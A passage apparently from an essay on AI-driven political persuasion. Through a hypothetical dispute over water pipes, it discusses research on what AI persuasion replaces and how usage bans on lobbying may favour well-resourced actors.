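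Hackenburg and colleagues caution that these benefits depend on what AI persuasion replaces. A model that is right four times out of five might leave Dana better informed if it replaces a misleading leaflet, but worse informed if it replaces the laboratory's report. People may also be unable to absorb so many claims or to tell which ones matter. The residents' opponents can also use cheap AI persuasion, so it may increase the amount of argument on both sides without changing who wins.

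Restrictions can also favour the powerful. Under OpenAI's ban on lobbying, the residents' group can't use ChatGPT to argue for new pipes. The water company is under the same ban, but it can hire canvassers or pay engineers to run its own open-weight model.
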